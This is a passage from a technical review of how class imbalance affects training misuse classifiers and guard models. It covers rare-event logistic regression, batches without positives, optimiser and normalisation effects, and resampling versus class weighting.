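where n is the number of examples and π their share of positives. When positives are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of positives. Allison's set with 20 positives gives −0.025, so the odds come out about 2.5% too low. Random sampling error in the intercept would be about 0.23 even if the model had nothing else to estimate, so for a model this simple the bias hardly matters. It also depends on how many positives there are, and barely on how many negatives surround them.

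### Precision follows the number of positives

King and Zeng also explain why a positive is usually more informative than a negative. In logistic regression, an example with predicted probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). If the model works at all, positives tend to have higher predicted probabilities than negatives. A typical negative might have p = 0.001 and contribute about 0.001, while a positive with p = 0.1 contributes 0.09, about ninety times as much.

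Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, turned this into a theorem about very large datasets. He let the number of examples n grow while prevalence falls towards zero, slowly enough that the number of positives n₁ still grows. The slopes stay fixed and the intercept falls. Writing θ for the true intercept and slopes and θ̂ for their estimates, he proved that

√n₁ (θ̂ − θ) → N(0, V)

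The right-hand side is a normal distribution whose spread, V, does not depend on n. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, so halving it takes four times as many positives. In the textbook result for a fixed prevalence, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In his simulations, the extra negatives contribute little. Each row is an average over 1,000 simulated datasets, and the errors are derived from the scaled figures in his paper.

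| Examples | Expected positives | Mean squared error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.0067 |

The dataset grows a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but the error falls only ninefold, which is close to the eightfold rise in positive examples.

Wang then found that a team can discard most of the negatives with no loss of precision in the limit, provided that the remaining negatives still greatly outnumber the positives. In a simulation with 100,000 examples and about 400 positives, cutting the negatives to roughly the number of positives made the estimates clearly worse. Keeping a little over 10% of the negatives, or about 25 per positive, was almost as good as keeping them all.

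The same pattern appears in a simpler problem, estimating the gap between the average positive and the average negative on a feature that has the same variance in both classes. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. With 1,000 positives, going from 1,000 to 10,000 negatives cuts the variance by 45%, but going from 10,000 to a million cuts it by only another 9%. A team with 10,000 negatives would gain far more from finding another 1,000 positives, which would cut the variance by 45%.

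Copying the positives is no substitute for collecting more, because the copies add no information. Wang found that copying can even raise the variance of the estimates, by up to 25%. This increase occurs because his procedure copies each positive a random number of times. If every positive were copied the same number of times and the weights compensated for the copies, the fit would be identical to the original.

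More negatives are still useful for other purposes. Setting a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of harmless inputs that the team did not train on. Wang's result also treats negatives as interchangeable random draws, but the negatives most likely to cause false alarms, such as questions from chemistry students, are rare. A random sample of a few thousand harmless prompts may include hardly any of them.

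### Where these results stop applying

The shift is constant only if the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. King and Zeng warn against breaking this condition by accident, as in a study that compares liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans. The patients all have cancer, but they have also all sought medical care, so a model fitted to this data can't separate the effects of the two. Safety datasets often have the same flaw, which adjusting the intercept would not fix. Fang and colleagues, for example, drew their harmless and harmful examples from different collections.

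The model may also have the wrong form. Suppose the real boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is curved, but the probe can only learn a straight one. Training then finds the straight boundary with the lowest average loss. A different class ratio changes which part of the curve contributes most to that average, so the boundary tilts. Rebalancing can therefore change how the probe ranks prompts, which moving the threshold can't do, but the new ranking won't necessarily be better.

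Overlap between the classes is another problem, and it is easy to mistake for class imbalance. The table shows recall for a detector that uses one number, which has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in each class. It covers three distances between the class averages and assumes that both distributions are known exactly.

| Distance in standard deviations | Recall at a cut-off of 0.5, prevalence 50% | Recall at a cut-off of 0.5, prevalence 0.1% | Recall at an FPR of 0.1% |
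|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 4 | 98% | 61% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 97% | 99.8% |

Rarity does little damage when the classes are far apart, even at a cut-off of 0.5, but when they are close the detector misses nearly every harmful example, and a better threshold raises recall only to 14%. More examples of either class would not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of both, so any further improvement would require an input that separates the classes better. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) also starts from the best possible classifier, and sorts problems by how steeply performance on the rare class falls as imbalance grows.

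The number of relevant examples can also be much smaller than the total number of positives. If only 20 positives concern cyberattacks, the classifier has to learn whatever is specific to cyberattacks from those 20. And if the mix of harms differs between the training data and traffic, the distribution of positives has changed, so a single constant no longer corrects all the scores.

Finally, a large model can fit every training example perfectly. In logistic regression this makes the best-fitting slopes infinite, so Wang's theorem does not apply. Penalised likelihood, which fits the regression while discouraging extreme slopes, always gives finite estimates. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* recommends it for rare events, partly because King and Zeng's small-sample correction overcorrects somewhat with fewer than 200 examples.

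Neural networks can fail in a related way. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Larger networks kept doing better on balanced data, but on imbalanced data, accuracy on the rare classes peaked at about 20 million parameters and then fell. In a small two-dimensional example, the decision boundary also ran very close to the rare examples, so new ones that differed slightly could fall on the wrong side of it.

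This looks like harm from the class ratio, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the count. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a class a hundred times rarer than the most common one would have about five, which a large network could easily memorise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that starting from a pretrained network helped far more on imbalanced data than on balanced data. Guard models and probes start from pretrained language models, so imbalance may harm them less, but the experiments covered only images and tabular data.

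### The best training ratio in a solvable model

Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Inputs are random points from a bell-shaped distribution in very many dimensions. A "teacher" labels a point positive if it lies beyond a flat boundary, and the further this boundary is from the centre, the rarer positives are. A "student", which also has a flat boundary, is trained to match the teacher's labels. The researchers could set the share of positives in training separately from the natural share and calculate how closely the student's boundary matches the teacher's in direction and in distance from the centre.

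The class ratio can itself do harm. If positives are scarce in the training set, the student can make few errors without learning the right direction, by pushing its boundary so far out that it calls nearly everything negative. A vast number of directions then work about equally well. On a balanced set, the same shortcut gets half the examples wrong, so the student has to find the right direction to make few errors.

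Yet Pezzicoli and colleagues found that the best share of positives in the training data is generally not one half, and that it depends on how rare positives naturally are, how much data there is and how noisy the training is. They model the noise as a temperature, which corresponds roughly to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Performance is best at low noise, where it hardly depends on the exact noise level, and degrades quickly once the noise passes a certain point.

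The best share of positives depends partly on how far they lie from the boundary. When positives naturally make up 50% of examples, the average positive is 0.80 standard deviations beyond the boundary. When they make up 0.1%, it is only 0.28 beyond, while most negatives are far away on the other side. Rare positives therefore help locate the boundary more than typical negatives do.

Other solvable models give different answers, so a team can't take a universal class ratio from this literature. *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (2024) finds that the learned direction is best without reweighting, however imbalanced the data, if both classes have equal variance and the boundary is midway between them. *Restoring balance* (2024) derives that equal numbers of examples from each class are optimal, but for performance on the training set, with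 well-separated classes and unlimited data.

Pezzicoli and colleagues' result also doesn't justify deleting negatives. They hold the total number of examples fixed, so raising the share of positives means obtaining more positives. Most misuse teams already have every positive they could find, so they face the problem Wang studies, which is what to do with the negatives when the number of positives is fixed.

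Whether misuse resembles the solvable model depends on the kind of misuse. The model divides a single population with a line. Chemistry questions are somewhat like this, because they range from homework to weapons and a policy draws a line somewhere in that range. Jailbreaks look more like a separate population, written by different people in a different style, and Pezzicoli and colleagues state that separate populations need a different theory.

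### Lee's attack types: good rankings, bad decisions

Lee's simulated sessions show which failures a threshold can repair. Besides separating attacks from harmless use, the detector gives each session nine probabilities that add up to 1: one for benign use and one for each of eight attack types. Choosing the most probable class gets 98.3% of sessions right, but mostly by calling them benign.

Lee reports macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of the nine classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The F1 of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Choosing the most probable class gives a macro-F1 of 0.295, and the best of his other rules gives 0.489.

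| Class | AUPRC | F1, most probable class | F1, best rule overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Jailbreak | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Bot farm | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Distillation | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Denial of service | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Credential abuse | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Harmful use | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Data extraction | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Agentic misuse | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

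For distillation, the detector ranks sessions well, with an AUPRC of 0.79, yet the obvious rule almost never picks that class. The large share of benign sessions, which Lee blames, can't be the whole explanation. That AUPRC means most of the top-ranked sessions are distillation. If the probabilities were calibrated against the true labels, many of those sessions would have a distillation probability above 0.5, and the obvious rule would pick them.

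The missing labels probably explain much of the rest. Because analysts confirm so few distillation sessions, even obvious ones are often labeled "benign" in training, and a detector that fits its labels will give distillation a low probability. Lee's training weights also lower that probability, since a benign session never counts for less than an attack. But if labels are missing at random within an attack type, all the probabilities for that type shrink by about the same factor, so their ranking is preserved and a lower threshold can recover the decision.

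The best rule does this in two steps:

- If the benign probability is at least 0.95, the session is benign.
- Otherwise, each attack type whose probability reaches its own threshold is a candidate, and the rule picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to threshold. If there is no candidate, the session is benign.

Suppose a session has probabilities of 0.88 for benign, 0.08 for distillation and 0.04 for bot farm, with thresholds of 0.02 for both attack types. The obvious rule picks benign. The two-step rule rejects benign because 0.88 is below 0.95, then picks distillation because its probability is 4 times its threshold, compared with 2 times for bot farm.

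The ratios and the benign floor both matter. Using the ratios without the floor gives a macro-F1 of 0.422, and F1 for distillation stays at 0.02. Using a lower floor of 0.65 and then choosing the most probable attack type gives a macro-F1 of 0.358. Together, the ratios and the floor also raise overall accuracy from 98.3% to 99.2%, because the obvious rule had labeled so many attacks as benign.

The change that produces these gains also lowers F1 for bot farms, denial of service and credential abuse, which the obvious rule handled tolerably. With the lower floor, bot farms reach 0.70 and credential abuse 0.61, but distillation stays near zero. A real team would also struggle to choose a rule. Lee tuned the thresholds on the operational labels, as a real team would have to, but compared the finished rules using the true labels, which no company has.

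Agentic misuse, where attackers use the model's tools as a platform for attacks, has a best F1 of only 0.04 under any of the seven rules. Its AUPRC is 0.006, so any threshold low enough to catch the real cases would also flag large numbers of other sessions. Data extraction does little better, with a best F1 of 0.24. Harmful use has an F1 of 0.47, which looks too high for its AUPRC of 0.25. This is probably because the rule compares attack types with one another and can assign a session to another type that is a stronger candidate, while AUPRC is calculated from one type's probability alone.

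Lee suggests that the detector does poorly on some types of misuse because they have too few examples or because its features miss the signal. An illustrative class distribution in his paper suggests that the features are the problem, at least for agentic misuse. It has 1,000 sessions of agentic misuse and 900 of credential abuse in about a million. If the real counts are similar, a shortage of examples can't explain why the detector's AUPRC is a hundred times higher for credential abuse than for agentic misuse. The detector doesn't read the prompts, and an attacker directing an agent may have much the same request counts and timing as a developer, however many examples the training set contains.

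Adjusting the decision threshold can fix some failures, but choosing the threshold still requires positive examples, and the rarest attack types have only a few dozen in the validation set. With 30 positives and a recall of 80%, the standard error of the recall estimate is about 7 percentage points, so a team could easily choose a threshold that works for those 30 sessions but few others.

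## What happens when most training batches contain no harmful example?

Suppose one training example in a thousand is harmful and each batch is a random draw of 32. Each example is harmless with probability 0.999, so the whole batch is harmless with probability 0.999³², or 96.8%. For prevalence π and batch size B,

P(no positive in the batch) = (1 − π)^B

| Prevalence | No positive, B = 32 | No positive, B = 128 | No positive, B = 1,024 | Batch size for a 95% chance of a positive |
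|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.5% | 27.6% | 0.003% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 88.0% | 35.9% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 90.3% | about 30,000 |

Moukpe, Chan and Zhang (2025) use the same formula in *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications*, a paper on forecasting rare events such as bursts of energetic particles from the Sun. They point out that a batch without rare cases produces an update that doesn't account for them. Nearly all the evidence on whether this harms the finished classifier comes from theory, image benchmarks and next-word prediction. Only one of the experiments, on a system called StepGuard, trains a guard model.

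### Many small pushes and one large one

The simplest classifier has one parameter, an intercept, and gives every input the same probability p. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is p − y for an example with label y, so the average slope over a batch is p minus the batch's share of positives.

If this model has already learned the correct base rate, p = 0.001, a batch with no positives gives a slope of 0.001, and training lowers the score slightly. A batch with one positive gives 0.001 − 1/32, or −0.030, and training raises the score thirty times as far. Batches with a positive occur about once in 32 updates, so the increases and decreases cancel out. Early in training, at p = 0.5, even a batch with one positive gives a slope of 0.47, so practically every update lowers the score until p falls below 1/32.

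The cancelling happens in any model trained with cross-entropy on random batches. Every example has the same chance of entering a batch, so the average gradient over all possible batches equals the gradient of the whole training set. Batches with no harmful example therefore don't teach a model that misuse never happens, but they do mean that the model learns about misuse from infrequent, large gradients.

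The drawback is that the batch slope is noisy, with a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)/B), or 0.0056 in the example. If the model's p is 0.002, twice what it should be, the average slope is only 0.001, so the noise is more than five times the signal. A batch of 1,024 would reduce the noise to about the size of the signal. Averaging over 32 batches of 32 would do the same, and this is roughly what happens if the learning rate is low enough that the parameters barely move between batches.

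Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down unusually large gradients, can make the model underestimate misuse. It shrinks the updates from batches that contain a positive but leaves the updates from empty batches unchanged. In the example, capping the slope at 0.01 makes the upward and downward updates cancel at p = 0.03% instead of 0.1%, so the model underestimates the rate of misuse threefold. In a large model, the cap applies to the length of the whole gradient, so the size of the error will differ, but batches with a positive that the model scored very low are still likely to hit the cap.

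### Why the rare class gets worse first

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) studied how performance on the rare class gets worse at the start of training while overall performance improves, an effect they call the minority initial drop.

Let g₁ be the positives' contribution to the gradient and g₀ the negatives' contribution. With a small learning rate η, one update changes the loss on the positives by approximately

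−η‖g₁‖² (1 + C cos α)

where C is the length of g₀ divided by the length of g₁, and α is the angle between them. The loss on positives falls only if 1 + C cos α is above zero. Early in training, C is roughly the class ratio. With 60 negatives per positive, the angle can exceed 90 degrees by less than one degree before the positives start to lose out. In the intercept-only model it is 180 degrees, because positives push the score up and negatives push it down.

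Francazi and colleagues trained a network on data with this 60:1 ratio, computing every update from the entire training set. Within the first pass, recall on the common class rose to 1 and recall on the rare class fell to 0. Batches with no rare-class examples can't have caused this drop, because every update used all of them. They also scaled each class's gradient to the same length before adding the two. After about 200 passes, this version had beaten the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

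Some of the drop is harmless. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows exactly how linear networks first learn the best answer that ignores the input, which for a classifier is the base rate. With 60 negatives per positive, moving from p = 0.5 to the base rate of 1/61 cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.08 but raises the loss on each positive from 0.69 to 4.1. Recall at the default threshold drops to zero, even though the ranking of inputs may be no worse. Once p reaches the base rate, the combined gradient from the 60 negatives is about as large as the gradient from the one positive, which fits Francazi and colleagues' finding that C tracks the class ratio only early in training.

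The drop can still mislead a team that compares settings after short training runs, because every setting may look useless on the rare class. AUROC or recall at a fixed FPR would reveal more than recall at a threshold of 0.5.

Small batches add another problem, because a gradient computed from one or two positives points partly in a direction specific to those examples, while one computed from thirty negatives is much closer to its class's average direction. When Francazi and colleagues scaled the class gradients batch by batch, the initial drop came back. They calculated that the share of useful signal a class loses this way is inversely proportional to its number of examples in the batch. The drop disappeared when they corrected for this lost signal, and also when they used a form of resampling that built every batch from equal numbers of each class.

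Scaling by class also needs at least one example of each class per batch. Francazi and colleagues mention that a program can discard batches that lack one, but if 0.1% of examples are harmful and the batch size is 32, it would discard 97% of all batches.

### Adam and rare classes

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. A parameter whose gradients are always small therefore still moves at a normal pace.

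*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) explains why Adam helps with rare classes. In its simplest example, each class k has its own parameter, and the total loss weights each class by its frequency π_k. After t updates, gradient descent leaves a fraction (1 − ηπ_k)^t of the initial error. With η = 1, a class that makes up half the data loses 99.9% of its error in ten updates, while a class that makes up 0.1% still has 37% of its error after a thousand. Raising the learning rate enough to help the rare class would make training unstable on the common one. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient. Class frequency changes the gradient's size but not its sign, so all the parameters move at the same speed.

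Researchers trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. Plain gradient descent on small batches made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. The researchers then reproduced the effect with images. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST, which have about 5,000 images each, so that rare classes made up half the data. With each update using the full training set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves.

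Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified problem in which all examples of a class are identical. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on class k shrinks as 1/(π_k t), so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss shrinks exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) extends the theory with another minimal model of the same kind of imbalance.

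These results cover tasks with thousands of classes, while a misuse detector usually has two. Kunstner and colleagues note that at 99:1, slow progress on the rare class hardly affects the average loss. But a misuse team cares mostly about that 1%. More importantly, Adam's advantage depends on the rare class having parameters largely to itself. A two-class probe uses the same weights for positives and negatives, so Adam can't speed up learning on one without the other. Adam should help more where a feature appears almost only in one rare kind of attack.

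The experiments don't measure how Adam performs when batches contain no positives, but a rough calculation is possible for a parameter that only positives affect. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a batch size of 32, it gets a gradient in 3.2% of updates. Under plain gradient descent, its average progress is 3.2% of what it would be with a gradient every time. Adam divides by the root-mean-square of recent gradients, which raises that to √0.032, or about 18%. So Adam makes up for much of the rarity, though less than it would if every batch contained a positive. Most teams fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant, so guard models probably get this benefit already.

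### Would larger batches help?

A larger batch is more likely to contain a positive, but Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that smaller batches gave higher test accuracy on highly imbalanced data, even though many of them contained no example of the rare classes. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at several class ratios and compared other batch sizes with 128. On balanced data, batch size made very little difference. They show the gains only as curves, without stating numbers.

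Most of the larger凑 batches also contained no images from the rarest classes, which makes the result less surprising. At a class ratio of 100:1, only five of the roughly 11,000 images in CIFAR-100 belong to the rarest class. A batch of 32 contains none of them 98.5% of the time, and a batch of 128 contains none 94% of the time. A batch would need about 1,500 images to include at least one of them half the time.

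Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that noise from small batches acts as regularisation, which discourages overfitting. In a separate test, a network trained without any special measures eventually fitted all its training images, including those of the rare classes, so its mistakes on rare classes came from failing to generalise. Fitting took longer with more imbalance. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent failed to fit the rare classes, but those experiments used thousands of rare classes, while Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used at most a hundred classes in all.

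A team training a misuse classifier can tell which problem it has from the loss on its training positives. If that loss is high, the model hasn't learned them yet, and longer training or a different optimiser may help. If it is near zero but recall on new positives is poor, the model has overfitted, and larger batches are unlikely to help.

The image experiments are weak evidence about the best batch size for a misuse classifier. A smaller batch means more updates per pass through the data, and noisier ones unless the learning rate is adjusted, so several things change at once. Accuracy averaged over many classes is also a poor guide to recall at an FPR of 0.1%. In the solvable model of Pezzicoli and colleagues, performance was best at low noise, which comes from larger batches or a lower learning rate. On three tabular datasets, which are more like session logs than images are, Shwartz-Ziv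 and colleagues combined small batches with two other changes and gained only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over an ordinary network.

### Losses that compare examples

Cross-entropy is computed for each example separately, but some other losses compare examples within a batch. A batch with no harmful examples can be a worse problem for those losses.

*Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) describes two such losses for a related task, detecting attacks in network traffic from as few as ten examples of each type. Both train a neural network to map each input to a point in space, with inputs of the same class close together.

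For two inputs at distance d, the contrastive loss is d² if they belong to the same class and max(0, m − d)² if they belong to different classes. The second term pushes the inputs apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m. The loss is still defined for a batch with no harmful examples, but every pair is then a same-class pair, and the network could reduce the loss to zero by mapping all inputs to one point. Batches with harmful examples push the two classes apart, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, only 0.2% of random pairs contain one harmful and one harmless input, and one in a million contains two harmful inputs.

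The triplet loss takes an anchor a, another input s from the anchor's class and an input o from the other class:

L = max(0, d(a, s) − d(a, o) + m)

With triplet loss, a batch that contains no harmful example has no valid triplets, so the average loss is zero divided by zero and the program has to skip the batch. One harmful example is enough to form triplets with a harmless anchor, but a triplet with a harmful anchor needs a second harmful example. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one in 2,000 batches of 32 contains at least two.

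Ranking losses also need both classes in a batch. They train for AUROC by comparing the score of a harmful input, s₁, with that of a harmless one, s₀, for example through log(1 + exp(s₀ − s₁)). An all-harmless batch contains no such pairs. Skipping these batches doesn't bias the loss, because the remaining batches still pair harmful and harmless inputs at random, but it leaves 97% of the loaded data unused.

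### What gradient accumulation repairs

Large batches often don't fit in memory. With gradient accumulation, the program processes several small batches and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters.

With cross-entropy loss, averaging the gradients from 32 batches of 32 before each update gives exactly the gradient of one batch of 1,024. If one example in 1,000 is harmful, this lowers the chance that an update includes no harmful example from 96.8% to 35.9%. The drawback is that the model gets one update instead of 32.

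Gradient accumulation helps much less with losses that compare examples, because the program still forms pairs and triplets only within each small batch. A triplet with a harmful anchor requires two harmful examples in the same batch. A single batch of 1,024 has a 27% chance of containing at least two, but with 32 accumulated batches of 32, the chance that at least one batch does is 1.5%. The program would have to store earlier examples to compare inputs across batches.

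Gradient accumulation can also give the wrong result when classes are weighted. PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function, for example, divides a class-weighted loss by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose a team weights positives 999 times as heavily as negatives, to give the two classes equal influence at a prevalence of 0.1%. In a batch of 32 with one positive, that positive gets 97% of the influence. But about 97% of batches have no positive, and in those the division cancels the weighting, so the negatives get all the influence. Averaged over batches, the positives have about 3% of the influence instead of 50%. The team can avoid this by dividing by a fixed number.

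### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation, which is standard in image networks such as ResNets, subtracts each feature's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. The result for one input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch.

In this example, a feature averages 0 for negatives and 4 for positives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The table shows a typical input's value after normalisation.

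| Batch | Typical negative | Typical positive |
|---|---|---|
| Half positives | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| One positive in 32 | −0.1 | 3.2 |
| Negatives only | 0 | – |
| Positives only | – | 0 |

If every batch contains a single class, a batch normalization layer removes the difference between classes that the classifier needs. When deployed, the network normally uses averages stored during training, so its features can also differ from those in any training batch.

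Layer normalisation averages over the features of a single input, or of a single token in a language model, so the rest of the batch has no effect. Language models use layer normalisation or a close variant, so guard models avoid this problem. A probe would have it only if its builder standardised the activations with averages from each batch instead of the whole training set. This difference is another reason to be careful about applying batch-size results from ResNets to these classifiers.

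### Reading logs in order

The formula (1 − π)^B assumes random draws. Logs are in chronological order, and misuse tends to come in campaigns, so a program that reads a log from start to finish gets a few batches full of positives and very long stretches without any.

Suppose the intercept-only model from earlier has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts at the correct value, p = 0.1%. The log has a million entries, and its 1,000 positives come one after another in a single campaign. The model ends its pass with p at about 0.03% if the campaign is at the start of the log, and at about 0.5% if it is at the end. The same data therefore give estimates of how common misuse is that differ seventeenfold. If the log were in random order, p would typically stay within about 4% of the right value.

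Files sorted by source cause a similar problem. If the harmful and harmless examples come from different collections, as Fang and colleagues' did, a program that reads one collection after the other can train on a single class for hundreds or thousands of updates. Shuffling the entire dataset before each pass solves this. Programs that stream data too large for memory often shuffle only within a buffer of perhaps 10,000 examples, which does little to mix in examples from a campaign a million entries away. A team that tests its detector on traffic from after the training period can still shuffle the training data freely.

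Moukpe and colleagues spread the rare examples evenly across batches. They sort the examples by the value they want to predict, divide the sorted list into as many groups as there are examples in a batch, and draw one example from each group for every batch. This guarantees a rare example in every batch only if there are at least as many rare examples as batches. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that requires batches of at least 1,000 examples. For every smaller batch to contain a rare example, the team must repeat rare examples or leave out common ones. The paper's main comparison also changes the loss, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the even spread.

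### Changing the mix for a guard model

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model that checks AI agents' actions before they run. After ordinary fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. An answer earns half the reward for the right safety label and the other half if it also names the right risk category.

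The experiments varied the ratio of safe to unsafe examples among the sampled answers, with and without weighting by class count. Each example's weight is the batch size divided by twice the number of examples in its class, so at a ratio of 25:75 each safe example has a weight of 2 and each unsafe one has a weight of 0.67.

| Safe : unsafe | F1, unweighted | F1, weighted | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted |
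|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25:75 | 81.24 | 82.62 | 79.57 | 81.48 |
| 75:25 | 83.16 | 83.36 | 84.00 | 83.33 |
| Difference | 1.92 | 0.74 | 4.43 | 1.85 |

Weighting made the model less sensitive to the mix, mostly by improving the result at 25:75. At 75:25, it raised F1 by only 0.20 points and lowered accuracy. The model may have done better with more safe examples because fine-tuning had left it too likely to label examples unsafe, with an accuracy of 91.1% on unsafe examples but only 69.3% on safe ones. If so, the best mix depends on which mistakes the model is making when reinforcement learning begins.

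The differences are small, and without repeated training runs, the comparison can't show how much of them is due to chance. When Zheng and colleagues tested one finished model three times, its scores had standard deviations of up to about 0.6 points, and separate training runs would probably vary more. F1 also depends on how readily the model labels examples unsafe, so the mix may have changed that without making the model better at telling safe examples from unsafe ones.

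Positives made up at least a quarter of the sampled answers in this experiment. If only one in a thousand were positive, the full StepGuard method would run into the empty-batch problem, because it adjusts its weights using the gap between accuracy on safe and unsafe examples in each batch. That gap can't be calculated for a batch with no unsafe examples.

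## Does resampling the training data help?

A team that can't find more harmful requests can still change how often it trains on the ones it has. Resampling does this by deleting negatives, repeating positives or controlling what goes into each batch. Most of the evidence on whether it helps comes from medicine and from related detection tasks, such as finding spam, software flaws and network attacks. The exception is TWGuard, the guard model that Chu and colleagues trained on both an imbalanced and a balanced mix.

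### How resampling works

Take a training set with 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives.

Random undersampling keeps all the positives and a random 1,000 of the negatives. Training is fast, but the classifier is never trained on the other 998,000 harmless examples.

Random oversampling draws positives with replacement until there are as many positives as negatives. It keeps every negative, but each positive appears 999 times on average, so a large model has many chances to memorise it.

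SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new positives instead of copies. It takes a positive xᵢ, picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other positives, xⱼ, and places a new point on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + u(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) chose among the five nearest neighbours.

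SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, so it needs numeric inputs, such as request counts or activations, and can't be applied directly to the text of prompts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, rule it out for source code because the result would probably not be valid code. Even with numeric inputs, Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) warn in *ST-GAT*, a paper on network attacks, that new points in a small, noisy class may be near-copies of existing examples or may fall among examples of another class. If a kind of misuse has fewer than six examples, some of the five nearest neighbours must belong to a different kind, and points interpolated between the two kinds may fall among harmless examples.

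A batch sampler changes which examples go into each batch without changing the dataset. *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen et al., 2023) describes batch balancing, in which the sampler picks a class at random, with equal probability, and then picks an example from that class. A milder sampler guarantees a minimum, such as one positive example per batch.

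| Method | Positives in a batch of 32 | Negatives used | Appearances of each positive per pass through those negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.03 on average | 999,000 | 1 |
| Undersampling | 16 on average | 1,000 | 1 |
| One guaranteed positive | 1 | 999,000 | 32 |
| Oversampling or batch balancing | 16 on average | 999,000 | 999 |

All three remedies fill the empty batches, but none of them adds a single new harmful request.

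### Sampling or weighting?

A team can also balance the classes by multiplying the loss on each example by a class weight. For prevalence π, the weights that give each class half the influence are 1/(2π) for a positive and 1/(2(1 − π)) for a negative. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a positive has a weight of 500 and a negative has a weight of about 0.5.

Let g₁ be the average gradient of the positives and g₀ that of the negatives. Balanced sampling draws each class half the time, so its expected gradient is ½g₁ + ½g₀. Weighting draws a positive with probability π and multiplies its gradient by 1/(2π), so the positives contribute ½g₁. The negatives likewise contribute ½g₀, which makes the expected gradient the same. In a million draws, balanced sampling uses each of the 1,000 positives about 500 times with a weight of 1, while weighting uses each about once with a weight of 500.

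The two methods differ in how much the gradient varies around that average. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out the variance for the case in which all examples of a class have the same gradient. For one draw and one parameter, with m as the expected gradient,

variance with balanced sampling = ½g₁² + ½g₀² − m²

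variance with class weights = g₁²/(4π) + g₀²/(4(1 − π)) − m²

If positive and negative examples have gradients of equal size and opposite sign, then at a prevalence of 0.1% the variance of the batch gradient is about 250 times larger with weighting than with balanced resampling, and its standard deviation is about 16 times larger. Larger batches reduce the variance by the same factor under both methods. Weighting makes each positive count for more, but it doesn't add positives to batches that have none.

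Such large, rare gradients limit the learning rate. In a small example, An and colleagues give one parameter a loss with two valleys, each belonging to one group of examples. The group with the deeper valley should have 60% of the influence but makes up only 10% of the data. With weighting, nine updates in ten do nothing near the bottom of that valley, and the tenth has a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, this update moves the parameter to the other side of the bottom, twice as far away as before, so it soon ends up in the shallower valley. With resampling, six updates in ten each halve the distance to the bottom. By the paper's formulas, weighting is stable near the bottom only up to a learning rate of 1/3, compared with 2 for resampling.

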